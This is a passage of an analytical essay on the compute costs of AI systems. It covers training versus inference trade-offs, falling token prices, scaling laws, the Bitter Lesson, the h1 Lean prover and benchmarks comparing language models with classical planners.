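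Developers can also plan for repeated sampling before they train a model. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fitted formulas to 106 small models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. For each training budget, they looked for the best model size when every model had the same inference budget. One pass through a model with 70 billion parameters uses about as many operations as 70 passes through one with a billion. Those 70 attempts give the smaller model a 97% chance of at least one success if it succeeds on 5% of its attempts, but only a 7% chance if it succeeds on 0.1%.

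The usual rule for getting the lowest error from a training budget is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Roberts and colleagues found that once they counted inference compute too, the best models were much smaller and trained on far more tokens than this rule recommends. They confirmed this by training such models, which kept their advantage after fine-tuning. However, their tasks were simple enough for models with under a billion parameters, and they counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. The result is therefore weaker evidence about hard problems, or about problems where the correct attempt can't be easily identified.

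When a model will answer few queries, it can make sense to train it less. *FLOP-Efficient Training* (2026) describes a method that stops training early and makes up the lost accuracy with extra inference, which reduced training compute by up to 92%. This suits a developer who expects to replace a model soon. If the model has to answer billions of queries, the extra inference would use more compute than the shorter training saved.

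Ruiloba Portilla estimated the exchange rate between training and inference compute for large models using GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. To score 70%, the best models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed about 111,000 tokens, and those trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. These token counts differ by a factor of 14, although Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25. The factor of 14 is very close to the factor of 15 in Hex, but this may be partly a coincidence because the comparison mixes models of different ages and designs.

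Counting tokens also exaggerates the difference in compute. A model with a tenth of the training compute is usually smaller, so it takes fewer operations per token. If it were a third of the size, 14 times as many tokens would take only about five times as many operations.

The table converts several estimates into the best ratio of training to inference compute, assuming each exchange rate holds throughout and costs per token are equal. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson made their estimate in 2023, before reasoning models. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses a simple version of their estimate in which doubling training compute halves the inference compute needed. Ord's estimate concerns only reinforcement learning and comes from the same o1 charts.

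| Estimate | Inference replaced by 10 times more training | Best ratio of training to inference |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, Hex | 15 times | 1.18 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | 10 to 100 times | 1 to 2 |
| Ruiloba Portilla, science questions, in tokens | 14 times | 1.16 |
| Ord, reinforcement learning | about 3 times | 0.5 |

Epoch AI cautions that Ord's figure relies on a few points from charts without numbers on their horizontal axes, and that reinforcement learning has probably become more efficient since. Reinforcement learning can also let a model do tasks that it could not do before with any amount of inference, which an exchange rate between training and inference compute doesn't account for.

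The differences between tasks may matter more than the average rate. Ruiloba Portilla compared gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two OpenAI models released on the same day. The larger model had about nine times the training compute and scored higher at every inference budget. It also gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more per token on tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents. Overall, extra tokens helped the larger model most on the harder benchmarks, where replacing training with inference would save the most.

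### Computing before the question arrives

A model often has the background to a question long before anyone asks it. For example, a coding assistant can read a company's code overnight, and a chatbot can keep a document from an earlier conversation. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) had models use the time before a question arrives to draw conclusions that might be useful later. The model rewrites the background to include these conclusions and answers each question from the new version.

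"Sleep-time Compute" (Lin et al., 2025) split mathematics problems into a description and a question, and had a language model write notes on the description before it saw the question. This preparation cut the tokens needed to answer the question to about a fifth for the same accuracy. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on school-level problems and 18% on AIME problems, though ten parallel sets of notes generally worked less well than five. When the model could use many tokens to answer, it did slightly better on the school-level problems without preparation, perhaps because the notes contained irrelevant material.

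Suppose preparation takes 5,000 tokens and cuts each answer from 1,000 tokens to 200. It saves tokens overall from the seventh question onward. Lin and colleagues counted each token at question time as ten times as expensive as a preparation token, because serving a waiting user quickly costs more. With that weighting, preparation here pays for itself on the first question. They also found that sharing the preparation among ten questions cut the average cost per question by a factor of up to 2.5, compared with using it for only one. Because the weighting reflects price, this is a saving in money more than in operations.

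The method worked best when the question was easy to predict from the background. A long report can raise thousands of possible questions, and a model wastes compute when it prepares for ones that are never asked.

### Price per token and cost per task

The price of a task of fixed difficulty has fallen quickly, but the cost of getting the best available answer has risen. Prices per token show only part of this. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) calculates that the price per million tokens fell 600-fold, from $60 for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. The median price fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports data from the payments company Ramp showing that the effective price firms paid per token fell 41% from March to September 2026.

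Lower token prices don't always make answers cheaper, because reasoning models write many more tokens. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore multiplies token counts by prices to calculate the cost of running whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of achieving a given score fell by a factor of about 5 per year on GPQA-Diamond and 12 per year on AIME-style problems. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, was also a factor of about 5 per year, but it was based on so few models that the cost could have risen.

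By one estimate, better algorithms account for a factor of about 3 a year in the fall in prices. The rest comes from cheaper hardware and from competition, which can lower prices without reducing computation. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023, so hardware explains only a small part of the fall.

Using fewer tokens can also reduce the cost of an answer. Epoch AI gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. The cost fell only about threefold because the newer model's tokens were more expensive. OODA Loop reports that GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, used fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar performance on a general index, but each token cost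 2.5 times as much, which outweighed the saving.

According to Gundlach and colleagues, the cost of running the best-performing model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. They explain this with an example in which inference becomes ten times cheaper, but gaining one more percentage point of performance takes 100 times as much inference, so the best score costs ten times as much as before. On GPQA-Diamond, they associate roughly half of the measured progress with higher spending on inference.

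People also give models longer tasks. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of an industry talk, puts agent tasks at 20 to 100 turns, each of which uses more tokens. A company's total bill can therefore rise even as every task it was already running gets cheaper.

How fast those older tasks are getting cheaper is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues' main estimates are that the cost falls by a factor of about 5 to 12 a year. Epoch AI earlier found that the price per token for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, but its analysis did not account for the longer outputs of reasoning models. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of reaching a given score on a general index fell by a median factor of 73 a year. Averaging the same data differently gave a factor of 32,000, or 27 without one outlying group. Epoch AI also notes that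 small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the cost of comparable work outside benchmarks may be falling more slowly.

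## The efficiency case for large neural models, premise by premise

Falling prices are one part of a broader argument that large neural models are the most efficient route to capable AI. The best-known version is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton found a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their own knowledge of a task into a program, which helped at first. Then the program stopped improving, and eventually a simpler method that used much more computation overtook it.

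Other researchers have since added arguments about prediction, shared training costs and hardware. The full case has five premises:

1. Computation keeps getting cheaper.
2. General methods turn extra computation into ability, while hand-written knowledge stops helping.
3. A model's error falls predictably as developers use more parameters, data and compute.
4. One model can spread its training cost over a very large number of tasks.
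5. The arithmetic in neural networks suits chips that perform many operations at once.

### Cheaper computation

Sutton thought the pattern recurred because researchers design programs for the computers they have, while the cost of computation falls exponentially. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips rises 49% each year. At that rate, the same computation costs a tenth as much after just under six years.

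The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days, in *A Better Lesson* (2019), that Moore's law was slowing. Prices have kept falling since, but partly because newer chips calculate with less precise numbers. AI chips have gone from 32 bits per number to 16, then 8, and for some calculations 4, so this source of savings is running out.

Cheaper computation also helps symbolic methods, though how much depends on how quickly the computation a method needs grows with problem size. Ten times the computation adds only about three variables to an exhaustive search, but more than doubles the problem size that a method with cubic growth can handle. At the growth rate Jones measured in Hex, it would let a developer train a perfect player for a board with one more row. Falling prices therefore favour neural models only if those models gain more from extra computation than the alternatives do.

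### Hand-written knowledge and Cyc

Sutton's evidence comes from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Chess supports his argument less clearly than he suggests. He attributes Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov to massive, deep search, but its chips also scored positions using about 8,000 features that people had designed. Later chess programs fit his account better, since Stockfish's developers eventually removed all its handwritten scoring rules.

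Sutton writes that modern vision networks build in only convolution and certain kinds of invariance. Convolution applies the same small filter across a whole image, so the network does not have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. Brooks pointed out that building this in is itself a use of human knowledge. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested a transformer that lacked most of this built-in knowledge. It did worse than convolutional networks when trained on 1.3 million images and slightly better when trained on 300 million. Built-in knowledge can therefore save a great deal of data and computation, but it becomes less useful as both grow.

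Cyc is the largest attempt to write down general knowledge by hand. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 to record things people rarely bother to say, such as that nobody can be in two places at once. He expected Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading, and in 1986 he thought this would take about 250,000 rules. Cyc now has about a hundred times as many facts and rules, but it still cannot learn the way he hoped.

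In a 2025 history of Cyc, Yuxi Liu estimated that the project took about 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or roughly $8 for each fact or rule. Cyc found some specialised uses, such as helping researchers at the Cleveland Clinic search patient records. Its developers wrote more than a thousand specialised reasoning modules because a general theorem prover was too slow on so many facts and rules.

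Cyc was not unusually expensive. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, so forty years of Cyc cost at most about as much as training two such models. But GPT-4 could answer questions on almost any subject, while Cyc remained useful mainly where its staff had written the relevant knowledge. Cyc also depended on labour, which does not become ten times cheaper every six years.

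Hand-written knowledge can be worth the effort, even though Cyc failed. Hundreds of people have written Mathlib, Lean's main library, and today's best AI provers depend on it. Mathematics has precise definitions, and Lean checks every entry in Mathlib. Cyc's staff had no comparable way to check whether a rule about everyday life was true in every situation where it might apply.

### The lesson also favours search

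Sutton's essay supports search as well as learning. He names them as the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computation, and in his account of chess, search beat methods based on human understanding of the game. A SAT solver contains no knowledge about circuits or timetables, and its clause learning works on any formula, so clause learning is a general method of the kind he recommends. His lesson counts against Cyc's rules much more than against resolution.

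But he overstates how well search scales, since extra computation lets an unpruned search go only a little deeper. Chess and Go programs gained so much from search because they also had good ways to choose moves and score positions. People designed these methods for Deep Blue, while AlphaZero learned them through self-play.

### A simple loop against specialised provers

Sutton's claim also applies to recent AI systems. Developers of AI provers have often divided the work much as a human mathematician would, with one language model planning a proof, others proving its lemmas and another reviewing the result. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this structure was worth having.

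Their program, h1, gives one general language model a Lean file to edit. Lean checks every edit and returns the errors and the remaining goals. When the model submits a proof, a separate program compares it with the original statement. If the proof fails, the model summarises what it has learned and continues until a proof passes or the money runs out. h1 does not instruct the model to plan, split the problem into lemmas or search in a particular order.

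The main test was PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from a university mathematics competition. The costs below are estimated averages per problem and include failures.

| System | Language model | Solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1, one run | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 598 | $1.08 |
| Goedel-Architect, best of four runs | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 597 | $1.47 |
| h1, one run | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 642 | $6.32 |
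| Goedel-Architect | Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 642 | $5.80 |
| h1, with extra attempts at two problems | GPT-5.5 | 672 | $17.86 |
| Aleph Prover | not matched | 672 | about $74 |

Goedel-Architect draws up a graph of lemmas and assigns them to separate agents. With the same model, the best of its four runs did no better than one long run of h1, even though Goedel-Architect also started from proofs in ordinary language. When it combined two models, it was slightly cheaper than h1 for the same score. This supports Sutton, because somebody had to design the specialised structure and it made little difference.

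The simple loop also did well on research problems. On five open problems posed by Paul Erdős, a single attempt by h1 succeeded 82.5% of the time, at an average cost of $121 per success. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which runs several provers in parallel and compares their partial proofs, succeeded 76% of the time at $317 per success with the same language model. But AlphaProof Nexus solved a sixth problem, on which all sixteen of h1's attempts ended because Lean timed out. MerLean, a specialised system, solved one more problem than h1 on a set of 23 doctoral-level theorems when both used Claude Opus 4.7.

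Simplicity was not sufficient, however. AxProverBase is also a simple loop, but it makes the model rewrite the whole proof after each round of feedback. With the same model and a limit of $20 per problem, it solved 18 of 100 PutnamBench problems, while h1 solved 69. More than 40% of AxProverBase's failed checks stopped at an invalid library import, which h1 prevents by loading all of Mathlib in advance.

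Moalla and colleagues then removed or changed parts of h1 to see which ones mattered:

- **Looking things up.** Without tools for searching Mathlib, inspecting definitions and testing fragments of a proof, h1 solved 49 of the 100 problems instead of 69. Any one search tool restored most of the loss.
- **Keeping the context.** A model can reread stored text at about a tenth of the price of new text. When h1 summarised its work after every step, it solved 50 problems and paid about twice as much for each as when it did so every ten steps, which produced 72. With 200 steps between summaries, rereading was cheap but h1 solved only 60.
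- **Thinking before acting.** Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 89 problems at $20.63 each on a low reasoning setting and 99 at $5.34 each on a high one, because it needed far fewer attempts.

People designed all of these features. Moalla and colleagues argue that human effort is currently most useful when it goes into the connection between the model and Lean, and less useful when it goes into instructions for finding a proof. They also acknowledge that models may have seen some of the benchmark problems in training, which could make the simple loop look better than it is.

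Every system in the study used both a language model and Lean, so the results concern only how much structure people should add around the two, not how neural models compare with symbolic reasoning.

### Scaling laws

The premise that error falls predictably uses a measure of error called *loss*. Raschka (2026) explains it in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If "chocolate" gets a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If it gets 0.1, the loss is 2.30. Developers average the loss over a long text that the model did not train on. They also report *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a loss of 1.94 has a perplexity of about 7, so it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven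 equally likely tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues published the first widely used scaling laws for language models in 2020. Wolfe, in *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, describes how they trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When a developer divides compute well between a larger model and more data, their formula is

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C is training compute and C₀ is a constant. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3.4%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.050) = 2²⁰, or about a million times as much compute.

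This formula cannot hold indefinitely, because it implies that the loss approaches zero, and nobody can predict text perfectly. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula with a minimum loss:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is an estimate of the unpredictability of the text itself. The other two terms are the *reducible loss*, which comes from having too small a model and too little data.

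Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusions with a model called Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of

1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94

To halve both reducible terms, a developer needs 2^(1/0.34) ≈ 7.7 times as many parameters and 2^(1/0.28) ≈ 11.9 times as much data. That means 540 billion parameters, 16.6 trillion tokens and about 91 times as much compute. The total loss falls only from 1.94 to 1.81, since most of it is irreducible. Halving the reducible loss again multiplies the compute by another 91.

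The two studies also gave different advice on how to use more compute. Given 100 times as much, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model about 29 times as large and used only 3.5 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about tenfold. Their model, Chinchilla, outperformed Gopher, which was four times its size and had trained with similar compute on much less data. Later researchers traced much of the disagreement to the 2020 experiments, in which Kaplan and colleagues used small models, left some parameters out of their count, and did not adjust the training settings enough for each model size.

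The 2022 formula also needed correction. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed its data from a published chart and found that the formula's coefficients fit the data poorly. Hoffmann and colleagues had also reported margins of error so narrow that more than 600,000 training runs would have been needed to obtain them, and they had probably done fewer than 500. The corrected exponents are about 0.35 and 0.37.

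| Published fit | Quantity halved | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | total loss | about 1,050,000 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | reducible loss | about 91 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | reducible loss | about 49 times |

If performance per dollar rises by 49% each year, a developer with a fixed budget needs about 11 years to get 91 times as much compute. Most of the growth in training compute has come from larger budgets. Data is another limit, although Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to about four times works almost as well as training on new text.

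Small reductions in loss can still matter a lot if the model guides a search. The loss is the average of −ln of each token's probability, so lowering it by 0.12 per token makes a typical 100-token text about 160,000 times as likely. If the same were true of the solution to a problem, the bound on Levin tree search would shrink by the same factor. A 91-fold increase in training compute would then save many times the compute it added on long searches. The probability of solutions to hard problems may rise by more or less than that of ordinary text.

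### What prediction scores leave out

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a strong version of the argument from prediction. It argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly use intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict or compress a very large body of data. Predicting and compressing are equivalent because a program can store a token that the model gave probability p in about −log₂ p bits.

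He supported this with the losses of 13 OpenAI models, measured on code the models had not trained on. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Raschka takes the data as evidence that further training on text still brings gains.

The data shows loss against date, not compute, so it does not directly test the scaling laws. The steep fall in 2026 could come from larger training runs, better data or better algorithms. Size does not fully explain recent progress. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, in many cases far fewer. Toby Ord has suggested that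 the shape of OpenAI's curve may be partly a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

The data from before 2026 is harder to reconcile with Pachocki's argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from what it did after the first stage of training, especially teaching models to reason.

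Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same objection. In Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage. But it does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese news report, gives the figures that he used, which combine many tests into one capability score:

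| Model | Capability score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 127 | almost the same as o1's |
| o1 | 142.5 | almost the same as GPT-4o's |
| GPT-4.5 | 137 | lower than o3's |
| o3 | 149 | higher than GPT-4.5's |

o3 was more capable than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 predicted text better. Epoch AI found a similar effect over time. After the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, the best score on its capability index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

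Even within the first stage, developers can predict the loss without knowing which abilities will appear at which level of loss. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted this for OpenAI's curve. Developers have had some success in forecasting results on particular tests. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and its success on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth. Meta made a similar forecast of Llama 3's performance on one science test. These forecasts require a test that smaller models can already partly pass, so they are least useful for new abilities.

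The premise therefore holds for text prediction but only loosely for ability. This weakens the claim that scale alone explains progress, but not the broader case for learned models, because reinforcement learning is also a general method that uses computation to improve a model.

### One model for many tasks

Training a general model takes an enormous amount of computation if the model is used for one task, but fairly little per answer if many people share it. Suppose training takes 10²⁶ operations and the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token. A 5,000-token answer then takes 10¹⁵ operations. If one company trained the model to answer 10,000 questions, each answer's share of the training would be 10²² operations, ten million times as many as it takes to write the answer. If users ask a billion questions a day for a year, the share falls to about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ operations, or 27% of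 the number it takes to write the answer.

Besides answering many questions, the model must be good at each task, and the h1 results support this part of the premise. AlphaProof, whose specialised training took about 80,000 TPU-days, solved 50 of 100 research problems with known solutions. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a small general model, solved as many in h1 with a limit of about $0.30 per problem. It also solved 43 of 100 advanced algebra problems, more than the 34 reported for the specialised prover Leanstral 1.5.

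The comparison is not entirely fair to AlphaProof, which appeared two years earlier. The general models also learned from Lean code and mathematics that people had written since then. But a developer who wants to prove theorems no longer needs a specialised training run, which is the saving the premise describes.

A general model wastes computation because every query uses parameters that have nothing to do with it. To check whether 91 is prime, the model in the example performs 200 billion operations for each token it writes. A short program tries dividing 91 by 2, 3, 5 and 7, and stops at 7 because it divides evenly. Developers reduce this waste by activating only part of the model, sending easy questions to smaller models or letting a model run ordinary programs.

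The initial work of building a symbolic solver is also spread over many tasks. The same SAT solver can check a chip design, plan deliveries or solve a problem about colouring the whole numbers, without being retrained for each task. However, someone must translate each problem into clauses, while a language model can start from an ordinary description. A general model therefore has the greatest advantage on tasks that are hard to state formally, and the smallest for a company that solves the same kind of formula every day.

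### Neural arithmetic and parallel chips

A graphics processor has thousands of small arithmetic units and runs the same instruction on many numbers at once, usually in groups of 32. This design is well suited to matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in a neural network. Multiplying a list of 4,096 numbers by a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 17 million multiplications, none of which depends on the result of another.

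Clause-based search is almost the opposite. In the earlier clause-learning example, clause 4 had to force e before clause 5 could force f or clause 6 could force g, so the solver could not do all three steps at once. The next clause it needs may be anywhere in memory, and fetching it can take far longer than checking it. If some clauses in a group of 32 need further work and the others don't, the processor handles the two cases one after the other while part of the group sits idle.

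Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REASON*, measured the difference on programs that combine neural networks with logic.

| Use of the processor | Matrix multiplication | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of maximum computing throughput | 96.8% | 14.7% |
| Arithmetic units in use | 98.4% | 29.3% |
| Data found in the fastest cache | 88.5% | 37.0% |
| Main memory bandwidth in use | 39.8% | 70.3% |

In AlphaGeometry, an earlier Google DeepMind system for geometry problems, the symbolic part performed 19.3% of the arithmetic operations but took 63.8% of the time. On average, a symbolic operation took about seven times as long as a neural one.

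Sara Hooker's essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, and warns against concluding from such figures that neural networks are the better idea. Chips suited to neural networks took decades to arrive. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later another group did the same task with two such cores and four graphics processors. Companies have since invested heavily in chips for neural networks, which makes it more expensive to explore anything else.

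REASON is an attempt to build hardware suited to logic. Wan and colleagues convert logical and probabilistic reasoning into a single type of graph, remove redundant parts, and run the result on a small chip with processing units arranged in trees. A signal can travel down a tree to many clauses at once, and the results travel back up. They report that the chip ran six mixed workloads 12 to 50 times faster than desktop and portable graphics processors and was 310 to 681 times as energy-efficient. It completed a task in 0.8 seconds at 2.12 watts.

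Those gains support Hooker's argument, since a large part of the disadvantage disappeared on a different chip. They probably overstate the benefit for ordinary solvers, which normally run on general-purpose processors, not graphics processors. Even a solver that is 50 times faster can exhaustively search only five or six more variables in the same time.

Part of the difference also seems inherent in the problems. Working out what follows from a set of Horn clauses is *P-complete*, so a method for doing it extremely fast on parallel hardware would give one for every problem in P, which most theorists doubt is possible. Solvers can still use many processors by splitting a search into separate parts, as Heule, Kullmann and Marek did for the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem.

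Language models also have a serial bottleneck, because they generate one token at a time. With a single user, the processor must fetch each weight it needs from memory to do only one multiplication and one addition with it. Providers avoid this by processing many users' requests together, so that each fetch serves all of them. Separate SAT problems share no clauses, so solving them together doesn't save memory fetches in the same way. The hardware premise is therefore correct for current chips and for providers with many users, though the hardware advantage is partly a result of past investment.

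### Arguments that scaling is not enough

In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue against the view that "scaling is all you need", citing persistent difficulties in getting large neural models to do symbolic reasoning reliably. They think combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning is the most promising approach, particularly where users need structured knowledge, explanations and trustworthy answers.

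Some evidence for this comes from the history of the models. OpenAI's progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 did not come from better text prediction, so the most literal version of the scaling view was wrong about those years. Wan and colleagues also report that combined systems consistently outperformed language models of similar size and could match much larger ones. But many of the systems they studied predate the models in the h1 experiments, and a lead over a model of similar size matters less when larger models keep getting cheaper.

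Belle and Marcus disagree with Sutton less than it first appears. Sutton recommends search as well as learning, and a language model that works with Lean is a neuro-symbolic system in the broad sense. The h1 results support this kind of combination, but they count against the narrower position that people must also supply the reasoning strategy.

Tiansi Dong, Mateja Jamnik and Pietro Liò raised a more fundamental objection in 2026, arguing that no amount of data and training can ensure reasoning as good as that of symbolic methods. Their test case is the syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion, such as "every dog is a mammal, every mammal is an animal, so every dog is an animal". Syllogisms have 256 possible forms, of which 24 are valid if each category has at least one member.

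They trained a network called Euler Net, which works with pictures of overlapping circles. Its accuracy fell to 56% on random test data. Repeatedly adding training examples raised this to 97%, with perfect results on eight types of syllogism. They argue that the usual training examples cannot distinguish all 24 valid types, and that teaching a network to go directly from premises to conclusion gives parts of it contradictory targets. Training also stops once accuracy reaches 100%, so it cannot improve the network further. Their alternative uses no training data. It represents categories as spheres and tries to arrange them to fit the statements.

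They also tested GPT-5, which could reach 100% accuracy on syllogisms but gave some incorrect explanations. GPT-5 came out in 2025, and much stronger models have replaced it. In h1, recent general models produced Lean proofs of up to 7,124 lines, in which every step had to be valid. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, also proved eight statements that had been listed as open problems. Models that learned from data can therefore carry out very long deductions, so Euler Net's weakness is a poor guide to what current models can do.

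The objection still holds for guarantees, because even 100% accuracy on a test does not prove that a model will be right on untested inputs. For syllogisms, a symbolic program can provide that guarantee with very little computation. Three categories divide the world into eight regions, each either empty or not, so the program can check any syllogism by going through at most 2⁸ = 256 cases. A current language model can write that program in a few lines.

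## What each method costs on the same problems

Planning is one of the few areas where researchers have given strong symbolic programs and strong language models the same problems. A planning task describes a starting situation, a goal and the available actions, and the planner has to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. For example, if a truck in Paris holds a package for London, the plan is to drive to London and unload the package. Researchers usually write such tasks in PDDL, a formal language in which they list the conditions each action requires and the changes it makes.

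Language models did badly at planning for several years. PlanBench, a common test, includes tasks that involve rearranging up to five blocks in at most 16 steps. In 2024 Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues used it to test OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. The model solved nearly all the ordinary block tasks, about half when misleading words replaced the names of the actions, and fewer than a quarter of a set with more blocks. A conventional planner solved every ordinary task, taking well under a second for each.

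### 360 new planning tasks

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2026) used much harder tasks. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 45 new ones in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each language model received the PDDL files and two worked examples from other domains, and had one attempt and no tools. The conventional planners, which included two winners from the competition, had one processor core, 8 gigabytes of memory and 30 minutes per task. A separate program checked every plan.

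| Domain (45 tasks each) | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 28 | 26 | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 18 | 31 | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting floors) | 10 | 10 | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
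| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 34 | 28 | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 32 | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| Total (of 360) | 204 | 227 | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, and the best planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234. The three planners have different strengths, though, and using the best one in each domain would have solved 253 tasks. Gemini beat the best planner for the domain in only four of the eight domains.

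The models did best where one repetitive routine solves every task. In Spanner, an agent walks along a one-way path to a gate where it must tighten nuts, and each spanner can be used only once. Picking up every spanner on the way always solves the task. LAMA's heuristic ignores that actions can use things up, so it badly underestimates how many spanners the agent needs. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch. This takes at most four actions per block, or about 1,900 for 477 blocks, and needs almost no search. The plans can be longer than necessary, but any valid plan counted. Corrêa and colleagues note that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find a shortest plan.

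To test whether the models relied on familiar words, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string, which makes no difference to a conventional planner. GPT-5 solved 152 tasks, down from 205, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 245 to 231. Gemini's reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the domains, such as Sokoban from its grid and boxes. Recognising them does not seem to explain its score, since its net loss was seven tasks in those four domains and seven in the four it never recognised. Gemini wrote many more tokens on the scrambled tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536.

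Progress was fast. GPT-3.5 solved none of the ordinary tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205, and stronger models have appeared since.

### The energy a plan takes

Corrêa and colleagues write that the language models used orders of magnitude more energy than the planners, but they did not measure energy use. DeepSeek R1, which solved 157 tasks, needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run.

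Other measurements allow a rough estimate. In *The Energy Impact of Domain Model Design in Classical Planning*, Georgievski, Tekin and Aiello (2026) measured the energy use of five planners on one processor core. An average run on standard versions of five domains used between about 5 and 460 joules. The language model figures in the earlier discussion of units imply roughly 14,500 joules for a 5,000-token answer, which is 30 to 3,000 times as much.

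The ratio changes when a planner cannot solve a task. The planners in this study drew about 13 or 14 watts, so one that ran for the full 30 minutes allowed by Corrêa and colleagues would use about 24,000 joules without producing a plan. That is more energy than the 5,000-token answer takes, but probably less than an answer near Gemini's limit would take. The planners' energy advantage is therefore largest on tasks they solve in seconds, as they typically do according to Corrêa and colleagues.

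### Small models with a solver

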